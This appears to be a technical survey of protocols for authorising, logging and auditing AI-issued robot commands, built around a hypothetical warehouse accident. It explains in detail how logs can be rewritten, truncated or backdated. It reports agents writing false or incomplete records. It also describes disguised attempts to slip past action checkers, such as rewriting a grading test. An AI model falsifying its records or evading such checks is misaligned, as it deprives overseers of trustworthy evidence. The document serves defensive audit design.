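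For the crate, the supervisor's token would identify the arm by its hardware number and list the permitted actions ("pick" and "place"), any forbidden zones, and limits on force and speed. Helixar's sample sets the limits at 50 newtons and 0.25 metres per second. The token also contains a digest of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If the weights on the robot don't match, the software must refuse the command. HDP-P is the only one of these designs in which a change of model can itself stop the arm. However, it has no field for confidence.

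The token also limits how irreversible an action may be. Class 0 covers actions that leave no lasting change, such as reading a sensor. Class 1 covers actions that somebody can undo with some effort. Class 2 covers actions that nobody can practically undo, such as cutting material, and a person must confirm each one. Class 3 covers irreversible actions that may also cause harm, such as a surgical incision, and requires explicit permission in the token and confirmation by a second authorised person. If no answer comes, the robot must stop safely.

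Ordinary picking and placing is class 1, so moving the crate would require a valid token and a log entry but no confirmation. The software must write that entry before it commands the motors, with the time, the class, and digests of the token and the model's weights.

The classes are sensible because a mistake in making a cut does more harm than a mistake in putting a crate on a shelf. But they classify an action by how the software expects it to go, so moving a crate can be class 1 even if the crate then slips and lands on someone's foot. Helixar does require the software to judge the class from the robot's real surroundings rather than a simulation, so a person near the arm should raise the class. This depends on how well the software detects the person.

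The available code checks less than the specification requires. *HDP-P*, the page for Helixar's Python package, lists checks on the signature, the irreversibility ceiling, class 3 actions, forbidden zones, and force and speed, but no comparison of the model's weights. In the sample program, the guard checks force and speed values supplied by the developer's code, so an arm that pushed harder than the supplied value would still pass.

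A larger problem is that HDP-P conflicts with HDP, Helixar's more general protocol. Every HDP-P token must also be a valid HDP token. In October 2026, Dalugoda changed HDP in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026) so that a token "MUST NOT be used as an input to any access decision", but HDP-P consists largely of such decisions. Asiri Dalugoda also wrote the research paper behind HDP-P.

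Dalugoda now treats an HDP token purely as a record for auditors, a change that followed criticism from a reviewer, Alan Karp. Karp argued that any check that can refuse a request is an access control system. Running a second one beside the first gives attackers another target, and the main system may treat the second one's refusals as faults. HDP-P dates from March, and its page still describes tokens as a check that can block requests.

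HDP also lets a computer system sign a token on a person's behalf, so the warehouse software may have produced what appears to be the supervisor's signature. The same issuer signs the entry for each agent that handles the task, so those signatures show what the issuer recorded, not that the agents agreed to it.

Unlike the other designs, though, HDP usefully records the person's request beside each agent's summary of what it understood the task to be. Dalugoda compares misunderstanding a task to an intern who goes out for a coffee and returns with a pound of beans. If the supervisor asked for a clear loading bay and the planner took that to include a crate awaiting inspection, the summaries might show where the misunderstanding began.

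### Whether an identity check may block a safety command

These specifications differ most over emergency stops and other safety functions. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026) gives each agent a signed "passport" with a trust level from L0 to L4. A gateway in front of the equipment checks the passport and refuses any command that requires a higher level. Controlling a robot arm requires at least L3, which means an organisation has certified the agent. Emergency shutdown commands in oil and gas plants require L4, with the agent's key held in secure hardware, and two gateways must verify them.

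These levels measure how well an agent has proved its identity, not how good its decisions are. They also differ between Sharif's two drafts, since L3 in the *Agent Audit Trail* means that both parties have verified each other. Model confidence appears once in the industrial draft, as a value of 0.94 attached to a command to lower a boiler's temperature. The gateway runs twelve checks on that command without using the confidence value, and doesn't record the value in the log.

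Sharif's case for the gateway rests on past attacks. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979, has no way to authenticate messages, so anyone who reaches the network can issue commands. In 2015, attackers used unsigned commands to cut off power substations in Ukraine. In 2017, the Triton attackers sent such commands to a plant's safety system, which is the best evidence that safety equipment needs protection too. Sharif overstates the pattern by finding it in "every major ICS [industrial control system] attack". The list includes Colonial Pipeline, where by Sharif's own account the intruders entered through a compromised remote connection and deployed ransomware.

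Morrison and Whiteside forbid any identity check that could block a safety function, because the identity system may fail at the same time as everything else. A plant must be able to shut itself down even when every network and key server is unreachable. They call a check that could prevent this "a safety regression introduced in the name of security".

The disagreement is only over signals that a safety function needs in order to act. In one of Sharif's examples, a compromised agent with a self-signed passport tries to open a safety relief valve, and the gateway refuses. Morrison and Whiteside's enforcement point would presumably refuse it too, because the agent has no principal, grant or approval. But Sharif also requires a minimum trust level for all inputs to safety functions, and gas detectors must carry passports at L2 or above. In Sharif's example of a sensor network, the message broker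 drops any reading that fails verification and raises an alert. If a gas detector's passport had expired, its warning might never reach the shutdown system.

If a gateway fails, Sharif requires it to block all traffic and a spare to take over within 100 milliseconds. Safety-critical systems must also have a bypass operated with a physical key. Those measures would help an engineer restart a plant, but a person turning a key is too slow to stop an arm that is about to hit someone. Morrison and Whiteside have the better argument for that case. Helixar Labs takes the same view and requires emergency stops to work independently of its token checks.

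Even so, the envelope's rule is unclear about emergency stops. Morrison and Whiteside list an emergency stop among the commands that the envelope is for, but later write that an emergency shutdown is not an agent's command. They probably mean to distinguish a stop that the agent requests from one that the plant triggers by itself. If a light curtain detects a person near the arm, the arm stops without an envelope. But if the planning model detects the person on camera and requests a stop, an implementer can't tell from the draft whether that request needs a grant, or even human approval.

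RCAN's sample threshold of 0.50 for emergency stops raises a similar problem, with confidence in place of identity. Suppose p is the probability that a stop is necessary, C is the cost of stopping needlessly and H is the harm if a necessary stop doesn't happen. Stopping is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

A threshold of 0.50 is therefore right only if a needless stop is as bad as the accident. If the accident is a thousand times worse, the arm should stop whenever the probability of an accident is above about 0.001. For a warehouse arm, it makes more sense to let anything request a stop but require full authority to restart the arm or switch off its light curtain.

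The table compares RCAN with the four designs.

| | RCAN | Command Authority Envelope | Agent Audit Trail | HDP-P | Sharif's industrial-control draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model field** | Provider and model, in an optional block | None | Optional | Digest of the model's weights | None |
| **Confidence field** | In the same optional block | None | Optional, in decision records | None | None; appears in one example |
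| **Source of authority** | Sender's role in an access token | Principal's grant, plus a person's approval for the highest risk class | No principal field; records the agent's trust level | Token signed by or for a person | Agent's passport and trust level |
| **Who signs** | The robot; each hop in a delegation chain also has a signature | Agent, principal and approver; the audit record is signed too | Agent or separate recorder, optionally | The person, or a system acting for them | Agent, site's certificate authority and gateway |
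| **When the record is written** | Before the command reaches the driver | Before acceptance, but must also state an unresolved outcome | Before, during or after, with a label | Before the motor command | After the device replies, in the worked example |
| **Behaviour offline** | Can run on a private network | Uses stored keys up to a set age, then refuses | Hash chain works locally; outside timestamps need a connection | Signature check works; class 2 and 3 actions need live confirmation | Uses stored revocation lists |
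| **Implementations** | OpenCastor and a Python kit; one registered robot | No interoperable ones; code for some components | Unnamed developers built on the March revision | Python package and online demonstration | None listed |

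## What hash chains and signatures can and cannot establish

Every design in the table protects its records with digests or signatures. The strongest claim for these methods is in RCAN's *Physical AI Safety*, which says RCAN's chained log exposes a change "by any party, including the operator". The chain exposes an edit to one record if the editor leaves the rest of the log alone, but not a rewrite of the whole log by the operator, as an example with three records shows.

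### A chain of three records

The digest of each record rᵢ in a chain is

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Real digests are too long to work out by hand, so take a toy hash function that uses only the reported confidence r, in hundredths, and keeps the last three digits of 31r + 17h. It would be hopeless as security, but its digests link up in the same way as real ones.

Suppose the arm's log contains three commands, with confidences of 0.91, 0.87 (the crate) and 0.90, and that h₀ is 0. Then:

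- 31 × 91 + 17 × 0 = 2,821, so h₁ = 821
- 31 × 87 + 17 × 821 = 16,654, so h₂ = 654
- 31 × 90 + 17 × 654 = 13,908, so h₃ = 908

After the accident, somebody changes the crate's 0.87 to 0.97 to make the move look less marginal.

| Record | Original log | Confidence changed, digests left alone | Confidence changed, digests recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91, digest 821 | 0.91, digest 821 | 0.91, digest 821 |
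| 2 (the crate) | 0.87, digest 654 | 0.97, digest 654 | 0.97, digest 964 |
| 3 | 0.90, digest 908 | 0.90, digest 908 | 0.90, digest 178 |

A verifier who recomputes the digests after the careless edit gets 964 for record 2, finds 654 in the log, and knows something is wrong. If the editor changes that digest to 964, the mismatch moves to record 3. Changing the digest there to 178 makes the log consistent again. With a real hash function and a million records, the editor can do the same with a short program.

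The only remaining trace is that the last digest, called the head, has changed from 908 to 178. To notice this, someone needs a copy of the old head from somewhere the editor couldn't reach. A chain therefore makes a log much easier to protect, but an outside party must still keep one digest, instead of a million records.

### The outsider, the agent and the operator

The protection a chain gives depends on who wants to change the record. An outsider who breaks into the log's storage without obtaining any keys can rewrite a plain chain, since computing SHA-256 requires no secret. A chain of keyed hashes prevents this. RCAN describes its log as an HMAC chain, although its sample record shows plain SHA-256 links. In RCAN's sample code, the developer's program supplies the HMAC secret. An outsider without that secret can't compute a valid digest for the altered crate record, but can still delete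 records from the end of the log.

A compromised agent with valid credentials can add false records to a log without altering existing ones. An attacker who controls the planning software can send a command through the normal channel, with a genuine access token and a false confidence of 0.97, and the log will preserve the false figure. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and making aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced, but the chain verified in all 28.

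If the enforcement point writes and signs the records instead of the agent, a compromised agent can't edit them later. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) uses this arrangement for agents on personal computers, but acknowledges that the log still contains what the agents claim to have done.

The operator is whoever runs the robot's software and holds its keys, here the integrator. After an injury, the integrator may have a strong motive to change the log, and nothing inside the log prevents it. The integrator can recompute a plain chain, recompute a keyed one with the secret, and re-sign every record with the robot's private key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for AI agents, acknowledges that a privileged user can rewrite its entire log and that only an outside copy of the head would reveal this. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), a log format for robots and other machines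 that may have no network connection, notes that the owner can also start a new chain and present the robot as new.

### Why a keyed hash cannot convince an outsider

The integrator's insurer needs the secret key to check the keyed chain itself. Otherwise, it has to take the integrator's word that the check succeeded. But anyone with the key can also forge records, so if the integrator shares it, each party could accuse the other of forgery.

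RCAN's watermark has the same weakness, made more awkward because its secret is the robot's private signing key. The public key can't be used to check the watermark, and the integrator can't release the private key because anyone who had it could sign messages as the robot. Others can therefore check the watermark only through the robot's public lookup service, which under RCAN's *AI Accountability* returns either the matching log entry, marked "valid", or an error.

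To an outsider, a successful lookup proves only what the robot's service returned that day, although RCAN presents it as proof that the watermark is genuine and that the command is in the log. If the integrator has rewritten the log, the service will return the rewritten entry. The watermark doesn't cover the confidence, so changing an entry's confidence from 0.87 to 0.97 leaves its watermark the same. If the integrator scraps the robot after the accident, there may be no service left to query.

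At the highest conformance level, the registry can choose to keep copies of lookup results, and a copy from before the dispute would be useful evidence. RCAN also has the robot sign each command with ML-DSA-65, which is a better solution because the signature is already in the message and anyone with the public key can check it. The watermark is useful for finding AI-generated commands in a log, but the signature is much better evidence of where they came from.

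### What signatures, timestamps and public logs add

An outsider can't forge a signature without the private key, and signatures also solve the insurer's problem with keyed hashes. Whether they restrain the operator depends on who holds the key. The integrator can use the robot's key at will, but shouldn't be able to use the supervisor's. Morrison and Whiteside's envelope depends on the operator not holding the approver's key. In a warehouse, the integrator may have set up the supervisor's key, so an investigator should ask who else could have used it.

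Outside timestamps deal with an operator who decides to change the record later. Suppose the integrator sends the head to a timestamping authority every minute. The stamp at 14:33:00 covers the crate's record from 14:32:07, so the integrator had 53 seconds in which to alter it. Any later alteration would produce a head that doesn't match the stamp. If t is the time in the record, T is the time on the stamp and Δ is the maximum delay, the verifier checks that

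t ≤ T ≤ t + Δ.

Without a maximum delay, the integrator could wait a week, decide what the record should contain, and get a genuine stamp for that version. The verifier therefore has to treat a late stamp as a failure. A stamp at 14:33:00 also can't prove that the record existed before the arm moved. To prove that, the software would need to get a stamp on the record itself before releasing the command.

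Timestamps leave another loophole. The integrator could keep two chains, one accurate and one falsely showing that a person had approved every command, and have both stamped every minute. After an accident, it could produce whichever looked better. The timestamping authority receives only digests and has no reason to compare them.

A transparency log makes this trick risky because other people can inspect the entries. Two different heads for the same robot and minute would look suspicious, but only if the site enters its heads under a fixed name and somebody checks them. Zhang notes that exposing a log operator who shows different histories to different people takes at least two verifiers who compare what they received.

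To check the proof that an entry is in the log, the verifier starts with the entry's own digest, x₀ = H(0 ‖ r), and combines it with one supplied digest sₖ at a time:

xₖ = H(1 ‖ xₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ),

with the two digests swapped when sₖ belongs on the left. The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry. The last result should equal the head that the log's operator signed. Each step doubles the number of entries covered, which is why a million entries need only 20 digests (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes per digest, the whole proof takes 640 bytes. In Zhang's tests, a proof from a log of 10,000 entries took 14 digests, or 448 bytes, as the same rule predicts.

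What hash chains and signatures can establish depends on who runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an append-only log under the operator's own control doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. If the warehouse has no internet connection and keeps its transparency log on site, the integrator may control that log too. One remedy is to have independent organisations, called witnesses, also sign the log's head.

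If a compromised agent records a false statement, these tools preserve it like any other entry. The only benefit is that the agent can't withdraw the statement later.

### Commands that never reach the log

If the software never recorded a command, there is no digest to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signing the log can't reveal such an omission. Suppose a robot arm makes forty moves in an afternoon, all with valid grants. If it also made a forty-first move without a grant and the software left that move out, the log would be identical and every signature would still verify. Someone who reads only the log therefore can't determine whether every move had a grant.

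Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. A single move that appears in an independent record but has no matching grant in a complete list of grants disproves it.

Records can be incomplete without anyone intending to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, and on 19 of 28 runs its records lacked tool calls the model had made. When the model sent several calls at once, the software refused them and recorded neither the model's reply nor the refusal. Some designs leave refusals out deliberately. Zhang's log is "complete" only for actions that pass the permission check and have enough budget, so a verifier couldn't use it to tell whether an agent had tried several forbidden actions before a permitted one.

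The remedy is to have somebody else keep a second record, and to check each record against the other. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the software and the model. In one set of runs, comparing the ledger with the log detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. A panel of people who saw only the logs did much worse, noticing 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the clean logs.

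A robot's records are easier to check than office software's because its movements leave traces in other equipment. The arm's controller records joint positions, and the warehouse's stock system may record where the crate ended up. A movement with no matching command suggests that the log is missing an entry, or perhaps that somebody used a hand-held controller. If a command was logged but the other equipment shows no matching movement, that suggests a failure or an invented record.

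However, Zhao's argument holds only if the audited party does not control the second writer. The integrator may run both the command log and the arm's controller. The warehouse owner's stock system is better evidence, since the owner and the integrator could well be on opposite sides of a claim. If the planning model runs on its provider's servers, the provider may also have a copy of each exchange.

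*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the receiving system sign a receipt for every request and publish it in encrypted form. In the crate example, the stock system could sign a receipt when it registered the move. The scheme fails if the stock system's owner colludes with the integrator. Figuera also acknowledges that no service had adopted it when the paper was written.

### Missing endings and wrong clocks

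Deleting the end of a chain is easier than editing the middle. If record 3 is deleted from the toy log, the remaining digests, 821 and 654, still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for genetic designs, therefore lets the verifier supply a head and a record count from outside the log. Sparysh and Verteletskyi include this attack in their published test data, where the shortened chain passes every internal check and fails only when the verifier compares its head with a copy from elsewhere.

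Truncation is more tempting after an accident because people usually stop the robot straight afterwards. This leaves the most important records at the end of the log, where an outside copy of the head may not cover them yet. If the site sends its head out hourly, at 14:00 and 15:00, the integrator has until 15:00 to delete the crate command. It makes sense to also send the head immediately after any emergency stop.

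A wrong clock can make an expired grant look valid. Suppose the supervisor's grant ended at 14:35 and the robot's clock was five minutes slow. A record made at 14:37:07 would show 14:32:07. An outside stamp at 14:38:00 would reveal the problem, because it would be nearly six minutes later than the recorded time and the system allows a delay of at most one minute. An error of a few seconds could still go unnoticed.

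Sparysh and Verteletskyi include in each record a rating of how far its time can be trusted, from "unknown" to "synchronised with a network". They order events by a running number and the time since the robot started. RCAN's robots can report whether their clocks are synchronised, but the fields for an AI command don't include this.

### Keys lost or revoked while the site is offline

Old signatures can still be verified after the private key is destroyed, as long as somebody has kept the public key, but nobody can verify a keyed hash chain once the integrator loses its secret. Early RCAN drafts gave each operator a single key that never expired. RCAN's *Key Lifecycle and Rotation* replaces this with keys that expire, so verifying signatures in a lawsuit three years after the accident would require an archive of the old public keys.

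A stolen key is harder to deal with. For example, the registry might revoke another robot in the warehouse at 14:00, after a break-in, when the site has lost its internet connection. Under RCAN's *Robot Identity Revocation*, the arm can rely on its last revocation check for an hour, and for another hour if it can't reach the registry. It then enters quarantine, in which it still accepts commands from robots with the same owner on the same network. RCAN's *Offline Operation Mode* allows such commands for up to 24 hours if the sender's access token hasn't expired. The arm could therefore obey the revoked robot at 14:32:07 and produce a record with nothing visibly wrong in it. A shorter limit would reduce this risk but stop more legitimate work whenever the connection failed.

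The problem continues after the connection returns. A thief can put any time on a record, so Figuera uses the time at which the transparency log accepted the entry instead of the signer's clock, and counts only entries accepted before the revocation. This works well for a connected site. But suppose the arm's own key is revoked at 16:00 and the warehouse uploads its stored records at 18:00. The rule would reject the genuine crate record along with anything the thief had backdated. The verifier would have no cryptographic way to tell them apart and would need another record from inside the warehouse.

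### Permission without movement

To distinguish permission to move from actual movement, Sparysh and Verteletskyi record the software's handover of a command and the command's result separately, and link the two records with a digest. If the software shuts down before a result arrives, it records the command as cancelled. This prevents an attempt from being mistaken for a completed job, but the result is still only what the software reported.

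Where a wrong value could be dangerous, Morrison and Whiteside recommend checking the result through a channel independent of the command. A barcode scan at the crate's destination would confirm its location, but it would take a camera or a witness to show whether the crate had hit anyone on the way.

### Checking the crate command

An independent expert investigating the accident could proceed as follows.

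1. Write down the exact claim, the records needed to test it and the rule for deciding, before opening the log. Zhao recommends this so that nobody can adjust the question to suit the evidence. The claim here might be that the enforcement point released this command under a valid grant and with a confidence of at least 0.85, and that the arm then moved the crate.

2. Obtain the public keys, timestamps and signed log heads from the organisations that issued them. This prevents the integrator from supplying both the evidence and the means of checking it.

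3. Recompute the chain from the last outside copy of its head before 14:32:07 to the first one afterwards. A match shows that nobody has changed, deleted or reordered those records since the later copy. The expert can do this with a plain chain, but a keyed one would require the integrator's secret.

4. Check the proof that the later head is in the transparency log, and the proof that the log has only grown since then. Look for a second head covering the same period. These checks show that the integrator committed itself to this history by a certain time, and may reveal that it also prepared another.

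5. Verify the signatures on the command record and the supervisor's grant, then check whether either key had been revoked before the log accepted the entry. This identifies the keys, but not the people or programs that used them.

6. Compare the record's time with the outside stamp, and both with the grant's expiry time. This shows whether the grant could have been in force when the software released the command.

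7. Find the configuration file whose digest the site logged before the accident, and compare its threshold with 0.87. This shows that the command met the site's rule. It doesn't show that the named model produced the command or that 0.87 was a reasonable estimate.

8. Match the command log against the controller's log and the warehouse owner's stock records, in both directions. This is the only step that can reveal an unrecorded command, and the best evidence that the crate moved.

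9. Give a verdict on each part of the claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. For anything undecidable, name the record that would have settled it. If the integrator has only an RCAN log and no outside copy of its head, the expert can't rule out a rewrite, and the missing record is that head.

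## Experiments and methods for proving which model produced a command

The robot's software writes the model's name in the crate's record, so a signature on the record can't show that the name is right. Even an honest entry such as "crate-mover, 2026-05" can cover different models or setups. The provider may update the weights without changing the name, or the integrator may run a compressed copy. Somebody may edit the system prompt, the instructions that precede every request. A smaller model may take over when the main one is unavailable.

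Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked whether three unofficial resellers of well-known language models were supplying the models they advertised. They compared fingerprints, which are characteristic patterns in a model's replies, with those of known models. Of the 24 services they tested, 11 failed the check and another three were suspiciously far from the official model. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, against 84 per cent for the real one.

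Those resellers worked outside official channels, so their failure rate is a poor guide for a robot maker with a direct contract. But official services can also go wrong without anyone lying. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that made replies worse for weeks before anyone found it. A log with the correct model name would not have revealed the problem.

### Replies signed by the provider

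If the warehouse's planner runs on its provider's servers, the provider can sign each reply. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a format for these signatures. Each signature covers digests of the reply and the weights, the model's name and version, the time, a number used only once and, optionally, a digest of the request. Further signed records link the signing key to one installation of the model, that installation to its weights, and the weights to the training data. An investigator could follow these links back from the planner's instruction to move the crate.

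The signature proves that whoever holds the provider's key named this model as the source of this reply, but not that the provider ran it. A provider that had quietly switched to a cheaper model could keep signing replies with the old model's name. The signature is still much better evidence than the integrator's own log entry, because it commits a second company to the claim.

Signing takes little work, but keeping the evidence usable takes more care. The draft recommends that customers reject signatures more than 300 seconds old, and it lets the provider remove an old key from its public list 30 days after replacing it. The warehouse should therefore verify each reply on arrival and store the key with it. The signed time also matters, because anyone with an account could obtain a genuine signed reply to the same request after the accident.

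If the model runs on the robot, the integrator would control the machine holding the signing key, so the method adds little. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed its replies this way, and the draft was due to expire in October.

### Digests of the weights

For a model that runs on the robot, the simplest approach is to record a digest of its weight file, which takes one pass through the file at start-up. If the digest in the crate's record matches a file the integrator kept, an expert knows which file to test.

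Linking that file to the provider's original release is harder. Robots often run quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of the publishers had recorded everything an outsider would need to recreate the quantised file from the original and compare the digests.

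Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections. The published information was enough to recreate only one. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor, the type used in many robots. One of these settings controls whether the processor multiplies and adds in a single step, rounding once, or in two steps, rounding twice. The difference in rounding can change the scale the program picks for a block of weights, which changes the stored file.

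A signature on the compressed file doesn't solve this, because a dishonest publisher can also sign a tampered file. Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever compresses the model sign a list of everything that went into it: the original weights, the compression recipe, the calibration data, the software environment and the parts other than weights.

Even with the right weights, the arm may not move as intended. A vision-language-action model typically outputs each movement as a number z on a standard scale. Other software converts it to physical units, using a range taken from the training data:

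movement = q₀₁ + z(q₉₉ − q₀₁),

where q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the low and high ends of that range. If z is 0.5 and the range runs from −10 to 30 centimetres, the arm moves 10 centimetres. If the software loads a range of −10 to 50 centimetres by mistake, the same output moves the arm 20 centimetres.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, tested this mistake by replaying recorded demonstrations in simulation, with the same outputs on the standard scale but a range from a related dataset. Success fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 out of 28 on one group of tasks, and from 26 out of 26 to zero on another. The replays didn't include a live model that could correct its course from the camera, so a real robot might do somewhat better. A weight digest would have been identical for the successes and the failures, so the record also needs a digest of the ranges, the gripper settings and the control rate.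 A site can check the ranges before the robot moves, since comparing two of them takes only arithmetic.

### Testing for a substituted model

When the model runs on someone else's server, the customer can't compute a digest of the weights but can test whether the replies fit the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defined the problem and compared how early tests performed against several ways of cheating, such as substituting another model for only some of the replies.

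Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, have since developed a test for this kind of partial swap. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model. After sending the service 200 ordinary requests, the auditor uses that copy to calculate how surprising each reply is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise of the reply's t-th token (a word or part of one), the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. Hₜ is the expected surprise at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. The auditor adjusts for how much randomness the provider allows in its replies, then counts the replies with z above 3. The service fails the audit if there are more of these than an honest provider would produce under any configuration.

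The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 apparently honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

The test was worst at detecting an older version of the same model, a change that an accident investigator might need to find. In one setting it detected the older version at most 7 per cent of the time, even when that version wrote a quarter of the replies. Robot instructions tend to be short, and when replies were at most 30 tokens long and the older version wrote a tenth of them, the detection rate was only 33 to 42 per cent. A failed audit also doesn't reveal the cause, since a service that only added its own system prompt failed 79 to 99 per cent of audits. Because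 the test is applied to a batch of replies, it can't show which model wrote the instruction behind the 14:32:07 command.

A vision-language-action model produces no text to test, but its owner can hide an identifying mark in its movements. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, developed such a mark to catch firms that resell a robot model without permission. These models generate each burst of movement from random noise z, into which the owner mixes a secret pattern r:

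z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr,

where β sets the strength of the mark. The mixed noise has the same statistical distribution as ordinary noise, so outsiders have nothing to detect. The owner later works backwards from the arm's movements to the likely noise and looks for the pattern.

In simulation, with 16 task attempts per audit, the researchers detected every marked model at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Heavy smoothing or jitter reduced the detection rate to below 20 per cent in one set-up. An owner can give each release its own pattern, so an investigator could use the method to identify which version an arm is running now. A single crate move would probably not provide enough evidence to identify the version.

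### Running the model again

An expert who has the weights can also run the model again on the same input and compare the output with the record. The main obstacle is rounding. Processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is, and the order affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different replies, even though the model was set to always choose its most likely token.

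Their own method has the provider and the verifier share a seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. For each possible token i, the software adds a random amount Tgᵢ to the model's score ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats this and measures how far the recorded token c falls short of the winner:

δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + Tgᵢ) − (ℓ_c + Tg_c).

The gap δ is zero when both sides pick the same token, which happened for more than 98 per cent of tokens. Rounding causes only a few small gaps, while a different model or setting causes more and larger ones. With 300 tokens, the researchers could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight.

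The provider does no extra work. The verifier has to run the model but can process a whole reply at once, which is faster than generating it. The method suits a model on the robot, or a remote one whose weights are public. An instruction to move one crate might be only 30 tokens long, so checking the whole shift's replies would give the expert better evidence.

*EigenAI* (2026) removes the noise instead, by controlling the hardware and software so tightly that every honest run gives an identical result. However, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be repeatable and still give different results. The expert would therefore need the same type of processor and the same software as the robot.

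To re-run the arm's movement model, the expert would also need the camera images, the joint positions and the starting noise. Computing time shouldn't be a problem, since ZR-0, the robot model in *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026), takes about 90 milliseconds to generate a burst of movement on one graphics processor. But Karvonen and colleagues tested language models, so someone would first have to measure how much the same robot model's movements vary between machines.

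A match proves that the model gives this output for this input, but not that it did so at 14:32:07. After the accident, an integrator with a copy of the model could invent a more convenient input and generate an output to match. To prevent this, the site would have to send digests of each input and seed to an outside log when the model runs.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation provides evidence of what was running at the time. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor computes a digest of the code and data loaded into this area, then signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier compares the digest with that of the approved software and model.

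Ordinary credentials can't prove which model produced a command, because an agent can hold a valid credential while running a compromised model (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). A report of what a robot arm is running also has to be tied to the command, because a report produced at 08:00 only proves what the arm was running at 08:00. One solution is to keep the key that signs commands in a protected area where only the approved software can use it.

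*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as an efficient alternative to mathematical proofs, which are far slower. But attestation requires suitable hardware and trust in the manufacturer. It looks like the best of these methods for a model in a data centre, and Sharif's draft has a place for an attestation report beside the provider's signing key.

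Hardware attestation is weaker on a robot. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), small devices usually have so little protected memory that most designs run only part of the model there, and the attestation report doesn't cover the rest in the same way. The integrator also has physical access to the robot in its own workshop. Resistance to tampering varies between devices, so an investigator should ask which physical attacks the maker has tested the device against.

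### Mathematical proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model with particular weights turns a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights. Unlike attestation, it doesn't depend on trusting a chip. But these proofs are slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion parameters.

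Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce this by having the provider prove only part of the calculation. The provider divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values passed between them. Only then does the auditor choose which chunks the provider must prove. The order matters because a provider that could predict the choice would put any false step in a chunk nobody would check.

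For a model with 70 billion parameters, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Two of the five are always the first and last chunks, so three come from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or about 1.9 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

Lim and Yong don't claim that their system is zero-knowledge. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In tests on a smaller model, that version chose the same next token as the ordinary one about 85 per cent of the time.

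Neither system could approve an arm's movements as they happen, because ZR-0 needs a new burst of movement in 90 milliseconds. It would be more realistic to commit to the planner's calculation at the time and prove it only after an accident, since the auditor can later ask for more chunks, or all of them. Even that suits a remote service better than a robot, because the 70-billion-parameter test needed a server with two terabytes of memory.

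### Robots that keep learning

All these methods assume that the model stays the same for long enough to identify it. If the arm learns from each day's work, its weight digest will be out of date by the next morning. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the robot's identity on its permissions instead. The operator writes down what the robot is for, what it must not do, which skills and bodies it may have and who may update it. A digest of that document becomes the robot's identity. The robot can keep learning within those limits, but any change that widens them needs the operator's signature and produces a new digest.

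Software between the model and the outside world enforces the document by checking what each action would do, whatever the model calls it. In the companion report *Governed Individuation*, the same researchers prove a limit on the chance that an action ever exceeds the robot's authority:

P(action exceeds authority) ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The three terms are the chances that the checker misjudges an action, that something bypasses the checker, and that somebody forges the digest. What the robot has learned doesn't appear in the formula, so bad learning can't raise the limit. The result still depends on how reliable the checker is.

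The researchers therefore tested the checker with 32 disguised attempts at forbidden actions, such as reading a secret file or rewriting the test that graded the agent. A checker that judged an action by its name let through 75 per cent of them. Searching for forbidden text reduced this to 50 per cent, and working out which file the action referred to reduced it to 25 per cent. A checker that followed the files the program actually opened let none through.

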